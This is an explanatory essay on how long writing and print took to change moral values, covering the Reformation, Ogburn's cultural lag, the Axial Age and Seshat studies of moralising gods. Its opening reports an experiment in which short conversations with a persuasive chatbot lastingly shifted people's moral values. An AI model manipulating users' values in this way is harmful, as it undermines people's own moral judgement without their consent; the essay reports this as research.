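# How long new communication media took to change moral values, from writing to AI assistants

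## What counts as a lag between a medium and a moral change

A communication medium is a technique for storing or sending language and images, such as writing, print, radio, television or the internet. Historians have tied several of these to large changes in what people hold to be right, wrong or sacred: writing to the ethical religions of the first millennium BCE, and print to the Protestant Reformation of the sixteenth century. How long did such changes take once the medium had arrived, and did the medium cause them? The question has become practical because more than a billion people now use AI assistants, conversational systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for advice as well as information. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which short conversations with a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral values,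 and the shift persisted. The coding instructions in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, include the warning that distortion of a user's values "may only become apparent over time". Nobody knows yet what such shifts add up to over decades, but the older media have existed long enough for their slower effects to appear.

Counting an AI assistant as a medium needs some justification because, unlike a book, it replies. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, group large AI models with writing, print, video and internet search because all of them give people access to information that other people have created. That seems right but incomplete, because an assistant can also tailor its arguments to one person, which a printed page cannot do. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral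 values* suggests this tailoring as a plausible reason why the changes in moral values lasted.

### Values, opinions, laws and habits

Moral values are what people hold to be right, wrong, sacred or worth living for. They differ from factual beliefs and from one-off opinions, such as a view on whether the council should close a road. The line between values and opinions is blurred, but a rough test is whether a view lasts for months and shapes judgements on matters other than the one that prompted it. The chatbot experiment does not clearly pass either part of this test. The shift outlasted the conversations, but this does not show that it lasted for months. It was also "domain-specific", which suggests that it stayed close to what the chatbot had argued about.

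Laws and habits are much easier to date than values, so historians often use them as a substitute. Imagine a German town whose council votes to abolish the Catholic Mass in 1526. The law changes that day, and behaviour changes the following Sunday, when people go to the new service because the town no longer has any other. Some of them may believe until they die that the Mass was holy and that the council stole it from them. The town's moral values may therefore change much later than 1526.

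A lag is the time between a start point in a medium's history and an end point in a moral change. The start point may be the medium's invention, its wide adoption, or its first use for moral teaching. The end point may be when the new value is first stated, officially adopted, commonly practiced, or held as a personal conviction. A single case therefore has twelve possible lags. Personal conviction is the hardest end point to date because most people never wrote theirs down. First statements are also easy to misdate because of recording bias, the error of dating a belief to its first surviving record.

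### From Gutenberg's Bible to the religious map of 1600

The lag between print and the Reformation depends on which dates are chosen. Johann Gutenberg set up his shop in Mainz by 1450 and had published his Bible by 1455, in about 160 to 180 copies, according to the Morgan Library & Museum's *Gutenberg Bible*. This start point considers only Europe; the Library of Congress points to evidence of movable metal type in Korea nearly a century earlier. Presses were in nearly universal use across Western Europe by 1480, according to the economist Jared Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2012). In October 1517, in the Saxon town of Wittenberg, Martin Luther issued ninety-five theses against abuses in the Church, and printed editions quickly appeared in Leipzig, Magdeburg, Nuremberg and Basel.

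Some towns adopted reforms almost at once. A University of Oregon table of town reforms lists a new poor law in Kitzingen, Franconia, in 1523, a preaching ordinance in 1524 and a baptismal ordinance in 1526. Nearby, Schweinfurt's church ordinances date from 1543 and those of Rothenburg ob der Tauber from 1559. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg gave Lutheran territories legal standing in the Holy Roman Empire. By 1600 most of the cities that would become Protestant had done so, and the Catholic Church had won some back.

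The table gives the number of years between each start point and each end point.

| Start point | Luther's theses, 1517 | First town reforms, 1523 | Peace of Augsburg, 1555 | Religious map of 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gutenberg's Bible, 1455 | 62 | 68 | 100 | 145 |
| Presses common in Western Europe, about 1480 | 37 | 43 | 75 | 120 |
| Luther's theses, 1517 | – | 6 | 38 | 83 |

The dates behind both the six-year lag and the 145-year lag are correct, so a reader could cite the first as evidence that new media work fast or the second as evidence that values change slowly.

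On the apparent meaning of "first use for moral teaching", the lag for print should be counted from 1455, not 1517. The first major book off Gutenberg's press was a Bible, and the Church was among the biggest early buyers of printing, including indulgences and works of popular piety. Print was first used for Luther's teaching in 1517, so a lag that starts there measures how fast his message spread once he had written it. It leaves out the sixty years when presses were running but the message did not yet exist.

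The end points are also hard to date. *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, in the online source collection German History in Documents and Images, gave princes and other members of the Imperial Diet, the Empire's assembly, the right to reform religion. They could require their subjects to accept the official faith or emigrate. The treaty excluded every confession except the Catholic and the Lutheran, and its drafters meant it to hold only until Christians reunited. The year 1555 therefore marks a provisional change in law. The Electoral Palatinate, a territory on the Rhine, changed its official confession four times between the late 1550s and the 1580s, and the same collection's *Ordering Protestant Churches* describes people there as "only partly receptive" to the new order. Their deepest convictions probably did not change with each official change.

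The map of 1600 looks more like a final result, but religious allegiances were still changing. After about 1580 a Catholic revival recovered most of the Austrian lands and Bohemia, according to the text accompanying the map *Confessional Divisions (c. 1560)*. The resulting religious geography lasted through the Thirty Years War and the population shifts of the Second World War. That is good evidence that conviction settled at some point, but not of when it did.

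The lag also depends on which value is meant. Rubin describes hostility to the papacy as deeply rooted well before the Reformation, with complaints about clerical privileges and indulgences growing through the century before it. If the new value is that the Church's privileges are wrong, some people held it before Gutenberg cast any type, so the lag from invention to first statement is negative. If it is Luther's doctrine that faith alone saves, about sixty years is a fair estimate.

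### Ogburn's cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn established the idea of "lag" in social science in 1922. He argued that inventions were changing a society's material culture (its machines, buildings and goods) faster than its laws, customs and morals could follow, so people lived for a time under rules made for conditions that no longer existed. He called the delay cultural lag and the resulting condition maladjustment.

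Ogburn's main test case was industrial accidents in the United States. In the nineteenth century an injured worker had to sue, and the employer could avoid liability by showing that the worker had accepted the risks of the job, or that the worker or a workmate had been careless. State compensation laws, which made payment almost automatic, spread in the 1910s, and Ogburn dated the change to about 1915. The date when the laws were first needed was much harder to set, because nobody had counted the early accidents. Ogburn took a death rate of one per thousand from figures for 1913, applied it to the 3.5 million men in industrial work in 1870, and got 3,500 deaths in that year. From this and from the growth of railways, coal and iron, he judged that the country had needed compensation laws since some time between 1850 and 1870. The lag was therefore 45 to 65 years, and the twenty-year range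 comes entirely from the uncertain start date.

Ogburn expected morals to be among the slower parts of a culture to change, because groups strongly approve of their customs and press their members to conform, and because changes in machinery often affect moral rules only through several intermediate steps. He allowed for exceptions, including religious movements that had spread quickly across whole regions.

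Ogburn's idea was popular from the 1920s to the 1950s, but critics objected early on that it was subjective, as *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* recounts. The objection has force, because measuring a lag requires someone to decide when a society ought to have changed. Briggle and Mitcham, in *Cultural Lag*, add that the metaphor implies progress, as though the slower part of a culture had merely failed to keep up, and that culture can also lead technology. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, rejects the hypothesis as scientifically and theoretically unsound, citing faults in its causal explanation, its measurement and its choice of cases.

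Most of these objections do not apply if a lag is only the time between two events that anyone can look up. Counting the years from print to the Reformation does not require believing that Germans should have turned Protestant in 1455. The objection about the choice of cases still applies, because pairing print with the Reformation means starting from a famous upheaval and looking back for a medium. A medium that changed nobody's values has no lag, so it never makes the list. Even careful measurements of the famous cases therefore cannot show how likely a new medium is to lead to any moral change.

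### Whether the medium determines, permits or speeds up

A lag is a length of time and does not show that the medium caused the change. Claims that a medium caused a moral change come in three strengths. The strongest is that the medium determines the change, so the change follows wherever the medium goes. A weaker claim is that the medium permits the change, which could not have happened without it but also needed other things. The weakest is that the medium only speeds up a change that would have happened anyway.

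*Introduction to Media History*, a chapter of the textbook *Revolutions in Communication*, contrasts technological determinism, the view that a technology's own characteristics determine how it develops, with social construction, the view that politics, economics and culture shape it. Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian theorist who wrote that "the medium is the message", is the usual example of a determinist, but he resisted the label and argued that media have deterministic effects only because audiences do not notice them.

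Printing alone did not make a place Protestant. Cologne was one of the leading printing centres of the German lands, and printing expanded rapidly in Italy in the 1470s, yet both stayed Catholic.

The claim that print permitted the Reformation has many more defenders. According to *Urban Trades*, from German History in Documents and Images, the Empire had 62 printing shops by 1500, and Luther's writings could not have spread as they did without modern printing. This leaves open whether the Reformation depended on those writings, since, as Rubin notes, reforming preachers often won towns over from the pulpit, though the preachers had themselves read the pamphlets. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, whose history of the printed book makes large claims for printing in general, called it "ridiculous" to make the Reformation the child of the press.

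It is hard to tell whether a medium permitted a change or sped it up, because we can't observe the sixteenth century without print. But the difference affects what a lag means. If a medium determines a change, the lag is the time the medium takes to produce it. If the medium only permits the change, the lag depends mostly on when the other necessary conditions are met, so the 62 years from Gutenberg's Bible to Luther's theses may reflect when Luther was born more than the effect of printing. If the medium speeds up the change, we want to know how much earlier the change came than it would have otherwise, which we can't calculate from the dates of the medium and the change.

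### Comparisons, instruments and effect sizes

Researchers usually test for cause by comparing places that had the medium with places that did not. Rubin compared cities in Central and Western Europe that had a press by 1500 with those that did not, checking which were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. In the simple comparison, cities with a press were actually less likely to turn Protestant. But printers had chosen large towns, university towns and the seats of bishops, where there were buyers for books and where the Church was often strong.

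Rubin adjusted for many differences like these, including population, bishops, universities and distance from Wittenberg. But researchers can adjust only for what someone has measured. Nobody has good figures for how many people in each city could read before printing arrived, and literacy may have affected both the demand for books and how people responded to Luther.

One way round this is to use an instrumental variable, a factor that affects exposure to the medium and affects the outcome only through that exposure. Rubin used distance from Mainz. Early printers were mostly Gutenberg's apprentices and business partners, and they kept the recipe for casting metal type secret, so printing spread outward from the city. Rubin first used distance from Mainz, together with the other measured characteristics, to predict whether a city had a press. He then found that cities with a higher predicted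 chance of a press were more often Protestant. By his estimate, a press by 1500 made a city 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530. The ordinary adjusted comparison for the same year had shown no clear effect.

The estimate assumes that distance from Mainz affected a city's adoption of the Reformation only through the press. If cities near Mainz were also more receptive to reform for some other reason, the estimate wrongly includes that effect. Rubin found that distance from Mainz did not predict whether a city had a bishop, governed itself as a free imperial city or belonged to the Hanseatic League, a network of trading towns, though such checks cannot rule out differences that nobody has thought of. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar had found that distance from Mainz was correlated with city growth in the sixteenth century, which could be another way that distance affected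 reform, but Rubin did not find this correlation among his own cities.

Percentage points suit outcomes with two values, such as Protestant or not. Surveys and experiments on values mostly use scales, which differ from study to study, so researchers convert the results to an effect size, written d. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores. Suppose people rate an act from 1 (always wrong) to 7 (never wrong), with a standard deviation of 1.5. If viewers of a programme average 4.3 and non-viewers average 4.0, d is 0.3 divided by 1.5, or 0.2.

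As a rule of thumb, the psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested treating an effect size of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. At 0.2, the average viewer scores higher than about 58 percent of non-viewers, assuming scores follow a bell curve; 50 percent would mean no difference. An effect of that size is too small to detect in any one person, but across a country it can be enough to turn a minority view into a majority one, if it lasts and other influences do not cancel it. An average can also move that far without anyone changing their mind, through generational replacement, as older people die and younger people with different values replace them.

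## Writing, from bookkeeping to scripture

Scribes in Mesopotamia and Egypt were writing by about 3000 BCE, mostly to keep accounts. The moral and religious teachings that some scholars credit to writing came roughly 2,500 years later. This lag is far longer than the one between print and the Reformation, and much harder to interpret, because historians disagree about whether moral values changed on a large scale in the first millennium BCE. Those who think they did disagree about writing's role.

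### Jaspers's Axial Age

*The Origin and Goal of History* (Jaspers, 1953) made the idea of one great change famous. Karl Jaspers, a German philosopher who published the original in 1949, thought the centuries between 800 and 200 BCE were the turning point of human history. He called them the Axial Period, and most later writers call them the Axial Age. China had Confucius and Laozi in these centuries, and India had the Buddha and the Upanishads, a body of philosophical scripture. In Iran, Zarathustra taught that the world is a struggle between good and evil. The Hebrew prophets preached in Palestine, and Greece had its first philosophers and tragedians. Jaspers counted Iran, Palestine and Greece together as the West, and thought that China, India and the West each changed without knowing of the others.

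In Jaspers's account, people began to question customs and beliefs that earlier generations had simply lived by. Wandering teachers, hermits and prophets trusted their own judgement and asked how a person ought to live. They also began to judge the gods of myth by moral standards, and so, in his words, "religion was rendered ethical."

These dates mark when the new ideas were first stated. Most people could not follow the new teachers, Jaspers wrote, and the old myths lived on in popular belief. Wider adoption came later, through empires such as Ashoka's in India, which promoted Buddhism, and the Han dynasty's in China, under which Confucianism took shape. Jaspers declined to name a cause. The sociologist Alfred Weber had suggested that horse-riding invaders from Central Asia disrupted the habits of the old civilisations, but Jaspers pointed out that Palestine had no such invaders and still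 produced the prophets. He thought that having many small, quarrelling states in a region was favourable but not sufficient. He discussed writing only as a tool that the earlier river civilisations needed for administration.

One could object that the Axial Age merely reflects the philosopher Karl Jaspers's admiration for certain thinkers. Jaspers accepted that value judgements entered into his thesis and that nobody could finally prove it, though researchers have since tried to test it statistically. If the Axial Age did not happen, the lag from writing has no end point, so the figures that follow assume his dates are correct.

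### The case for the Greek alphabet

The best-known argument that writing caused a change of this kind concerns Greece. *The Consequences of Literacy* (Goody and Watt, 1963) begins with what happens to traditions in societies that do not write. Jack Goody, an anthropologist, had done fieldwork in northern Ghana among the Gonja, who said that Jakpa, the founder of their state, had made his sons rulers of its divisions. The first written version of the story, from around 1900, gave Jakpa seven sons, one for each division whose chief could become king. Sixty years later, two of the divisions had disappeared and the Gonja told the story with five sons. The change need not have been deliberate, because people who rely on memory tend to forget whatever no longer matters, and without a record to compare, they do not notice the difference.

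A written text does not adjust in this way. The Greeks wrote down the Homeric poems between about 750 and 650 BCE, and later readers could see that the poets contradicted one another and offended the readers' own ideas about the gods. Around 540 BCE the philosopher Xenophanes complained that Homer's and Hesiod's gods did "everything that is disgraceful and blameworthy among men". This clear first statement of a moral objection came about two centuries after the Greeks adopted the alphabet.

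Egypt and Babylonia had writing long before Greece did. Goody and Watt argued that there was no comparable challenge there because the scripts were too hard to learn. A reader of Egyptian or Assyrian had to learn some six hundred signs, and a reader of Chinese at least three thousand. Literacy therefore stayed with a small class of officials and priests, who had an interest in keeping things as they were. The Greeks took over a Semitic script of twenty-two consonants and turned some of the letters into vowels. Plato allowed three years for learning to read and write. By the fifth century, Goody and Watt thought, most free citizens of Athens could read its laws. But they wrote that it was hardly possible to determine whether the alphabet had caused the Greek innovations or was only a necessary condition for them, and they doubted that the evidence would ever settle it.

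The classicist Eric Havelock was less cautious. In *Preface to Plato* (1963), he argued that the Greeks lived by oral tradition until about 700 BCE, and that the alphabet had its effects only once many people, not just a few scribes, could read fluently. In *The Alphabetic Mind* (1986), he put the whole transformation at 300 to 400 years. His argument was about grammar. Verse that has to survive in memory tells of people doing things, because actions in rhythm are easy to recall. Readers can go back to a written text, so its author can write sentences that say what something is.

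Havelock's test case was the Greek word for justice, *dikē*. In Hesiod's *Works and Days*, composed soon after Homer, justice runs a race, weeps as men drag her away, and sits beside Zeus to report on the wicked. Hesiod also writes of justices in the plural, which may be straight or crooked, but he never defines the word. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether justice is telling the truth and returning what one has borrowed, and the rest of the work pursues a definition. Havelock concluded that moral philosophy was a product of alphabetic literacy and appeared in Athens between about 450 and 350 BCE. Counted from 700 BCE, the lag is 250 to 350 years.

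Havelock went further and claimed that moral judgement, in the sense of applying universal norms of right and wrong, began there. That seems too strong. Hesiod already warns lords that the gods are watching those who give crooked judgements, and most people would call that a moral judgement. Havelock has good evidence that Greeks changed how they argued about justice, but much weaker evidence that they changed what they thought was just, which is the change that a lag in moral values should measure. His larger claim still has support. *The Coming Classics Revolution* (2016), for example, credits the alphabet with unleashing science and the first clearly articulated abstract thought.

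### Readers who never went to school

All of this evidence comes from texts by people long dead, and it cannot show whether reading changed the way they thought. Psychologists tried to answer that question by studying living people. In the 1960s Patricia Greenfield asked Wolof children in Senegal to sort pictures and objects by form, function or colour and to explain their groupings. Children who went to school changed the basis of their sorting more often, and Greenfield and Jerome Bruner argued that writing promotes mental development. But the schoolchildren had learned to write and to answer a teacher's questions in the same place, so the comparison could not show which had made the difference.

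Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole separated the effects of literacy from those of schooling by studying the Vai of Liberia. The Vai have their own script, devised in the nineteenth century, which they teach one another outside school and use mainly for letters and records. Other Vai learn Arabic by studying the Qur'an, or English in school. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Scribner and Cole compared these groups with Vai who could not read and found no general gain in abstract thinking from literacy alone. Schooling improved how well people explained their answers. Readers of the Vai script did better on a few tasks close to what they used it for, such as giving clear instructions to someone who was not there. In *Literacy without Schooling*, they urged researchers to study how particular societies organise and use literacy instead of looking for its general effects.

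The Vai result is strong evidence against the idea that learning to read and write changes how a person thinks. It is weaker evidence against Goody and Watt, whose mechanism requires a body of old texts, such as Homer, that readers can dispute. The Vai wrote letters and kept account books but had no such texts.

A second difficulty is that few people in the ancient world could read. *Literacy and literacies* describes the early uses of writing as restricted to "tiny elites", which nobody disputes for Egypt or Mesopotamia. For Athens, Goody and Watt relied partly on ostracism, a vote to banish a politician in which 6,000 citizens had to scratch names on pieces of broken pottery. But scratching one name is a poor test of reading, and not every voter scratched his own, since archaeologists in Athens found some 190 pieces naming the general Themistocles in only fourteen handwritings. The historian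 William Harris, in *Ancient Literacy* (1989), estimated that about five to ten percent of the population of classical Attica, the territory of Athens, could read and write. His estimate is low partly because it covers the whole population, of which adult male citizens were a minority, but he also doubted that most citizens were literate. If Harris is right, Havelock's condition of widespread fluent reading was never met, and the arguments about justice took place among a small group.

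The claims of Goody and Havelock came to be known as the literacy thesis, and its critics concluded that little of it held up. John Halverson argued in 1992 that Goody's case for effects on thinking had collapsed. In *Olson on literacy* (online 2009), Halverson concluded that the psychologist David Olson, who had tried to trace scientific thinking to literacy, lacked the evidence and coherence to support any significant effect. From the 1980s, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, anthropologists began to turn from writing as a technology with effects of its own to the social setting in which people use it. Ungureanu (2013), in *On Goody, his critics, and beyond*, reports that Ruth Finnegan thought reading and writing practices too varied for sweeping generalisations, and that Maurice Bloch objected to treating a writing system as a cause on the grounds that only people act.

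Goody never gave up his thesis about writing, but he weakened it. By 1986 he was arguing that the introduction of writing "helps to" make the implicit explicit and to extend what people can do together. He wanted to move "some of the weight" of historical explanation onto communication, and said he did not intend to confine analysis to either material or ideological factors. Ungureanu, defending Goody, points out that he typically compared societies by degree. One literate society's religion might be less local than that of one oral society, for example, or its law more formal. In this form the thesis is hard to refute, and it no longer predicts any particular lag between the arrival of writing and its effects.

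### Assmann's three steps

The German Egyptologist Jan Assmann kept the link between writing and the Axial Age but dropped the alphabet and the literate mind as explanations. In *Tradition, Writing and Canonisation*, Assmann (2015) argued that historians should have been asking what a society uses its script for, because the type of script matters little. In his account, that use changed in three steps, and only the last changed the world.

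At first, people used writing only for the tasks they had invented it for. In Mesopotamia these were economic and administrative. Egyptians used it mainly for bookkeeping, with some use on monuments and in ritual, and in China writing seems to have begun with divination. Palace scribes in Bronze Age Greece kept accounts in a script called Linear B, which disappeared when the palaces fell.

The second step came when people used writing for what Assmann calls cultural texts, the stories and teachings from which a community learns who it is. Mesopotamian scribes collected the sagas of King Gilgamesh into a continuous epic towards the end of the third millennium BCE, and the first truly literary texts in Egypt date from the beginning of the second. Both societies had by then been writing for more than a thousand years. Assmann argues that the delay came about because these texts did not need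 writing. People remember myths and moral norms because they have poetic form and matter to those who tell them, but they need written records to keep track of a year of grain deliveries. People also performed the old texts with music, dance and ritual, and a scribe could record only the words.

Even then the texts kept changing. Editors added to the Book of Isaiah long after the prophet's death, and copyists inserted their own explanations into the text. The Egyptian Book of the Dead began as a loose collection of funerary spells, and each papyrus contained its own selection. It later became a book of 167 spells in a fixed order.

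The third step, which Assmann calls secondary canonisation, stopped these changes. The community declares a text closed, so nobody may alter a word, but everybody must still understand it and live by it. Because the language keeps changing while the text does not, people need interpreters, who must keep their commentary outside the text. In the Book of Nehemiah, Ezra reads the Law aloud to the people in Jerusalem, and the Levites, members of the priestly tribe, go among them explaining what it means. Assmann thinks communities took this step independently only two or three times: in Palestine with the Hebrew Bible and in India with the Pali Canon, the scriptures of an early Buddhist school, both between the fifth and second centuries BCE, and possibly in China with the Confucian classics. The Christian and Muslim canons followed the Hebrew example.

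In Assmann's account, the canon mattered more than the invention of writing partly because schools and teachers made sacred texts available all the time. People had previously encountered these texts at festivals and had to wait for the next one. Anyone can also join a religion by learning its canon, so belonging no longer has to depend on descent or on living near a temple. Judaism kept its stress on descent, but the other world religions did not. Believers can also claim that a fixed text is true for everyone, which sets them apart from unbelievers. Assmann's argument does not require many readers, since people can listen to the text, as the crowd in Nehemiah does. Harris's low literacy figures are therefore a serious problem for Havelock but not for Assmann.

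Assmann rejects the emphasis on the vowelled Greek alphabet for much the same reason. Egypt and Mesopotamia reached the second step without any alphabet, and the Hebrew Bible became a canon in a script that had no vowels.

A canon does not always have these effects, which is a weakness in Assmann's account. Alexandria produced two canons in the third century BCE. Scholars there selected the Greek classics and wrote commentaries on them, while Jewish translators turned the Hebrew scriptures into Greek. Assmann himself says the results could hardly have been more different. The Bible drew its authority from God and became the basis of a world religion, while Homer and the tragedians became models of good writing and conduct. The technique was similar, so the difference must lie in what people believed about the texts. Empires complicate the account further, because the canon of the Hebrew Bible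 took shape under Assyrian, Babylonian, Persian and then Greek rule, and Assmann thinks political unification also had something to do with the rise of universal religious ideas.

### How long each step took

The lags from Assmann's steps to the Axial Age differ greatly. The starting dates in the table are rounded, and the third row puts the start of canonisation at about 450 BCE, close to the usual date for Ezra. A negative lag means the step came after the moral change.

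| Start point | Axial Age begins, 800 BCE | Midpoint, 500 BCE | Axial Age ends, 200 BCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing for accounts, about 3000 BCE | 2,200 years | 2,500 years | 2,800 years |
| Writing for central texts, about 2000 BCE | 1,200 years | 1,500 years | 1,800 years |
| Fixed canon with commentary, about 450 BCE | –350 years | –50 years | 250 years |

The bottom row is evidence against the idea that canonisation produced the new moral ideas, since the Hebrew prophets were denouncing injustice well before the canon that contains them was closed. Assmann's third step explains how such teachings lasted and spread, and he makes the same point when he criticises Jaspers for conflating the writing of great texts with their canonisation. He adds that nobody knows how many earlier texts of comparable importance were lost before they could enter a canon. The apparent burst of genius around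 500 BCE may partly reflect which texts later generations chose to keep copying.

One Egyptian case suggests that some of these ideas were older. According to Assmann (2005), in *'Axial' Breakthroughs and Semantic 'Relocations' in Ancient Egypt and Israel*, Egyptians of the third millennium expected a trial after death only if somebody brought an accusation against them. By the early second millennium, they believed that everyone who died had to pass an examination before a divine court. This moral religion appeared some twelve centuries before the Axial Age and at about the same time as Egypt's first literary texts, which would make the lag from the second step close to zero. But Assmann attributes the change to the collapse of the Old Kingdom, not to writing. Its monumental tombs lay in ruins, and people who had counted on the memory of later generations for their immortality now looked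 to the god Osiris to judge them. He similarly explains Israel's covenant with God as a response to the fall of Jerusalem and the exile in Babylon.

Within a single society, the lag also depends on which stage of literacy it is measured from. The Hebrews adopted their script in about the eleventh century BCE. The scholar Solomon Gandz, quoted by Goody and Watt, thought that for centuries the written Law was a holy object kept beside the Ark of the Covenant, while ordinary people learned by listening. An official text open to anyone to study came only with Ezra, some six centuries after the script. Gandz reckoned that writing often takes several centuries, and sometimes a millennium or more, to come into general use after it is introduced.

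### Scripture without writing

India is the hardest case for any version of the thesis. The Brahmins, the priestly class, memorised their oldest sacred texts, the Vedas, instead of writing them down. Elaborate methods of recitation kept the wording stable over many generations, and the Brahmins developed traditions of interpretation around the texts. So India had fixed texts and commentary, the two marks of Assmann's third step, without books. Buddhist monks likewise recited the Pali Canon for centuries before it was written down, which Sri Lankan chronicles date to the first century BCE.

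Assmann discusses the Indian case in a footnote. He says that memory there had become so perfect that it could stabilise a text as writing does, helped by the texts' strict poetic form. He thinks the Brahmins avoided writing mainly because they feared the texts would reach the wrong people, a worry Plato also had about books. This is an important concession, because if trained memory is enough, then the cause of the change, so far as there is one, is a community's decision to fix a text and explain it. Writing would then be only the most convenient way to carry out that decision.

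Goody replied that such exact memorisation is itself a habit of literate societies, and that the Vedas may owe their fixed form to the influence of writing. The dates do not settle the matter. Goody and Watt cite an estimate that Indians adopted a Semitic script in about the eighth century BCE, but the earliest large body of Indian inscriptions is Ashoka's, from the third century. The Buddha probably taught in the fifth. If the estimate is right, writing preceded him by about three hundred years, much like the Greek lag. Going by the inscriptions, he taught some two centuries before there is secure evidence of writing in India.

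## Whether writing changed morality or only recorded it

A society whose oldest text on justice dates from 600 BCE may have adopted a new value in that century, or it may have held the value for a thousand years before writing it down. Reading single texts more closely does little to show which happened, because the evidence would be the same either way. Some researchers have therefore compared many societies at once. Much of this work uses Seshat, a databank in which research assistants, advised by historians and archaeologists, record the size, government and religion of past societies century by century.

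### Twelve traits in ten regions

In 2018 the Seshat team published a test of whether the Axial Age happened when and where Jaspers put it. The test covered the five regions scholars usually call axial (Greece, Israel-Palestine, Iran, India and China) and five that most accounts leave out (Egypt, Turkey, Italy, Cambodia and Japan). The added regions matter because a supposed cause of the Axial Age explains little if it was equally common in places that had no Axial Age.

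The team then broke the idea into twelve traits, which Whitehouse, François and colleagues list in *Was There Ever an Axial Age?*, the conclusion to a later Seshat volume. Seven are mostly moral, including punishment for moral wrongs, all-knowing gods who care how people behave, and rules that bind rulers and commoners alike. The other five concern government and include a formal legal code and a way to remove a bad ruler. The team marked each trait as present or absent in each region for each century from the third millennium BCE to the second millennium CE.

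Many of the traits were much older than 800 BCE. By the end of the third millennium BCE, Egyptians connected *maat*, the proper order of the world, with justice and fairness, and they had a developed legal system. The Hittites of Anatolia may have tied moral rules to divine punishment by about 1500 BCE. In Mesopotamia, scribes of the late second millennium used older material to compile the *Šurpu*, a ritual text that names legal and moral sins. The Levant, home of the Hebrew prophets, had ten of the twelve traits before the Axial Age began, largely because Egypt had ruled the area. Greece was the main exception. Its philosophers introduced new moral ideas, but the gods of ordinary Greek religion cared more about correct ritual than about how people treated one another.

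Recording bias makes beliefs look younger than they are, so it cannot account for these early dates. This makes the Egyptian evidence strong. The Indian evidence is weaker because the early dates proposed for Hindu moral teaching rest on limited sources.

A defender of Jaspers could accept all these scores, because a mark of "present" does not distinguish an Egyptian official's duty to be fair from a Hebrew prophet's attack on an unjust king, and that difference mattered to Jaspers. The team conceded that they could not measure changes in ways of thinking directly, and they left the role of literacy to future research. Their result therefore undermines the date of 500 BCE, on which the 2,500-year lag from writing depends, but it does not test whether writing caused anything.

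In the later volume, Whitehouse and colleagues found the twelve traits most concentrated in the two thousand years after the first millennium BCE. They answered the question in their title with "sort of", because there was no single age but many large societies passed through a similar stage. They also cite a comparison of ethnographic writing on 60 societies, which found seven rules of cooperation, including returning favours, helping one's group and respecting property. People always considered these rules good where they appeared. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the axial religions mostly restored old morals by new means, after early states had overridden them with slavery, human sacrifice and the rule of god-kings. If that is right, writing can't have created the basic rules, though it may have helped to enforce them among strangers.

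### From the sages to their followers

The 2018 test also highlighted the long gap between the great teachers and the mass adoption of their teaching. Confucius died in 479 BCE, but Confucianism did not become the dominant or widely popular ideology in China until roughly five centuries later, under the Han, around the start of the Common Era at the earliest. The Buddha's teaching won the support of the emperor Ashoka in the third century BCE, about two hundred years after it began. Monks were still reciting it from memory, so written scripture did not determine how fast it spread there. People in Cambodia knew of Buddhism by the fifth century CE, but it became the state's central ideology only in the eleventh. Greek philosophy never replaced traditional religion among ordinary Greeks or Romans.

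These delays are a problem for any theory in which the sages themselves changed the world. Defenders of the Axial Age often reply that it had a second phase, in which empires and world religions spread the sages' teaching to the public. But this second phase has no fixed length, so the theory can fit almost any date, and its supporters place the whole change anywhere from 1400 BCE to 650 CE.

Adopting a religion could also change morality less than its texts suggest. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, Christianity brought a stronger moral message to Italy, but inequality and autocracy grew there at the same time. Buddhist, Christian and Muslim societies all continued to tolerate slavery.

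### Moralising gods and the first million people

A second Seshat project studied one moral belief, that gods or other supernatural forces punish people for wronging one another. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan and others had argued that this belief helped societies to grow, because strangers who think a god is watching are less likely to cheat each other. This became known as the Big Gods hypothesis, after Norenzayan's name for such gods.

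Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019), in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, used data on 414 societies from 30 regions to test whether moralising gods appeared before or after societies became complex. They counted a society as having moralising gods if its people believed in a supreme god who enforced morality, or in any supernatural process, such as karma, that punished unfairness, failure to return favours or disloyalty to the group. They combined 51 measures, including population, territory and levels of government, into a social complexity score from 0 to 1.

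Twelve regions had complexity scores from both before and after the first sign of moralising gods. Complexity rose more than five times faster before the gods appeared than after. If the gods had helped societies to grow, it should have risen faster afterwards. In ten of the twelve regions, the gods appeared within a century of the society passing a score of 0.6, which corresponds to about a million people. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that belief in moralising gods did not cause societies to grow large but might have helped to hold them together afterwards.

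They considered whether belief in moralising gods was older than the records. In nine of the twelve regions, writing came before the first evidence of such gods, by 400 years on average. This, and the lack of evidence for moralising gods in most societies without writing, suggested to them that the belief was not widespread before writing existed. The argument is weaker than it looks, because if Assmann is right that people first used writing for accounts and administration, we should expect several centuries without written evidence of the belief, however old it was.

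### How a belief reaches a database

The letter appeared in *Nature* and drew a reply within weeks. In the final version of that reply, *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) showed that the databank listed moralising gods as unknown in 490 of 801 observations (61 percent), present in 299 and absent in only 12. Each observation covered one region in one century. The code behind the letter had changed every "unknown" to "absent", and this was not mentioned in the letter.

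The unknowns were concentrated among the less complex societies. Of the 390 observations with a complexity score below 0.4, only eight had any information about moralising gods, so the finding that small societies lacked them came almost entirely from gaps in the data. Treating a gap as an absence also means assuming that any belief in such gods was recorded and that the record reached the databank.

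Beheim and colleagues list what must happen before Seshat records a belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. First, people must come to hold the belief, and a historian of morality wants to know when that happened. The gods must punish the right kind of wrongs, since the letter counted unfairness, ingratitude and disloyalty but ignored murder and theft. Somebody must write the belief down in enough detail, and the text must survive until modern scholars can find and read it. Finally, Seshat's researchers must find the scholars' work and enter it correctly. A delay at any of these steps makes the belief appear later than it did, and none of them is likely to make it appear earlier. Beheim and colleagues call this "forward bias", which is the same as recording bias.

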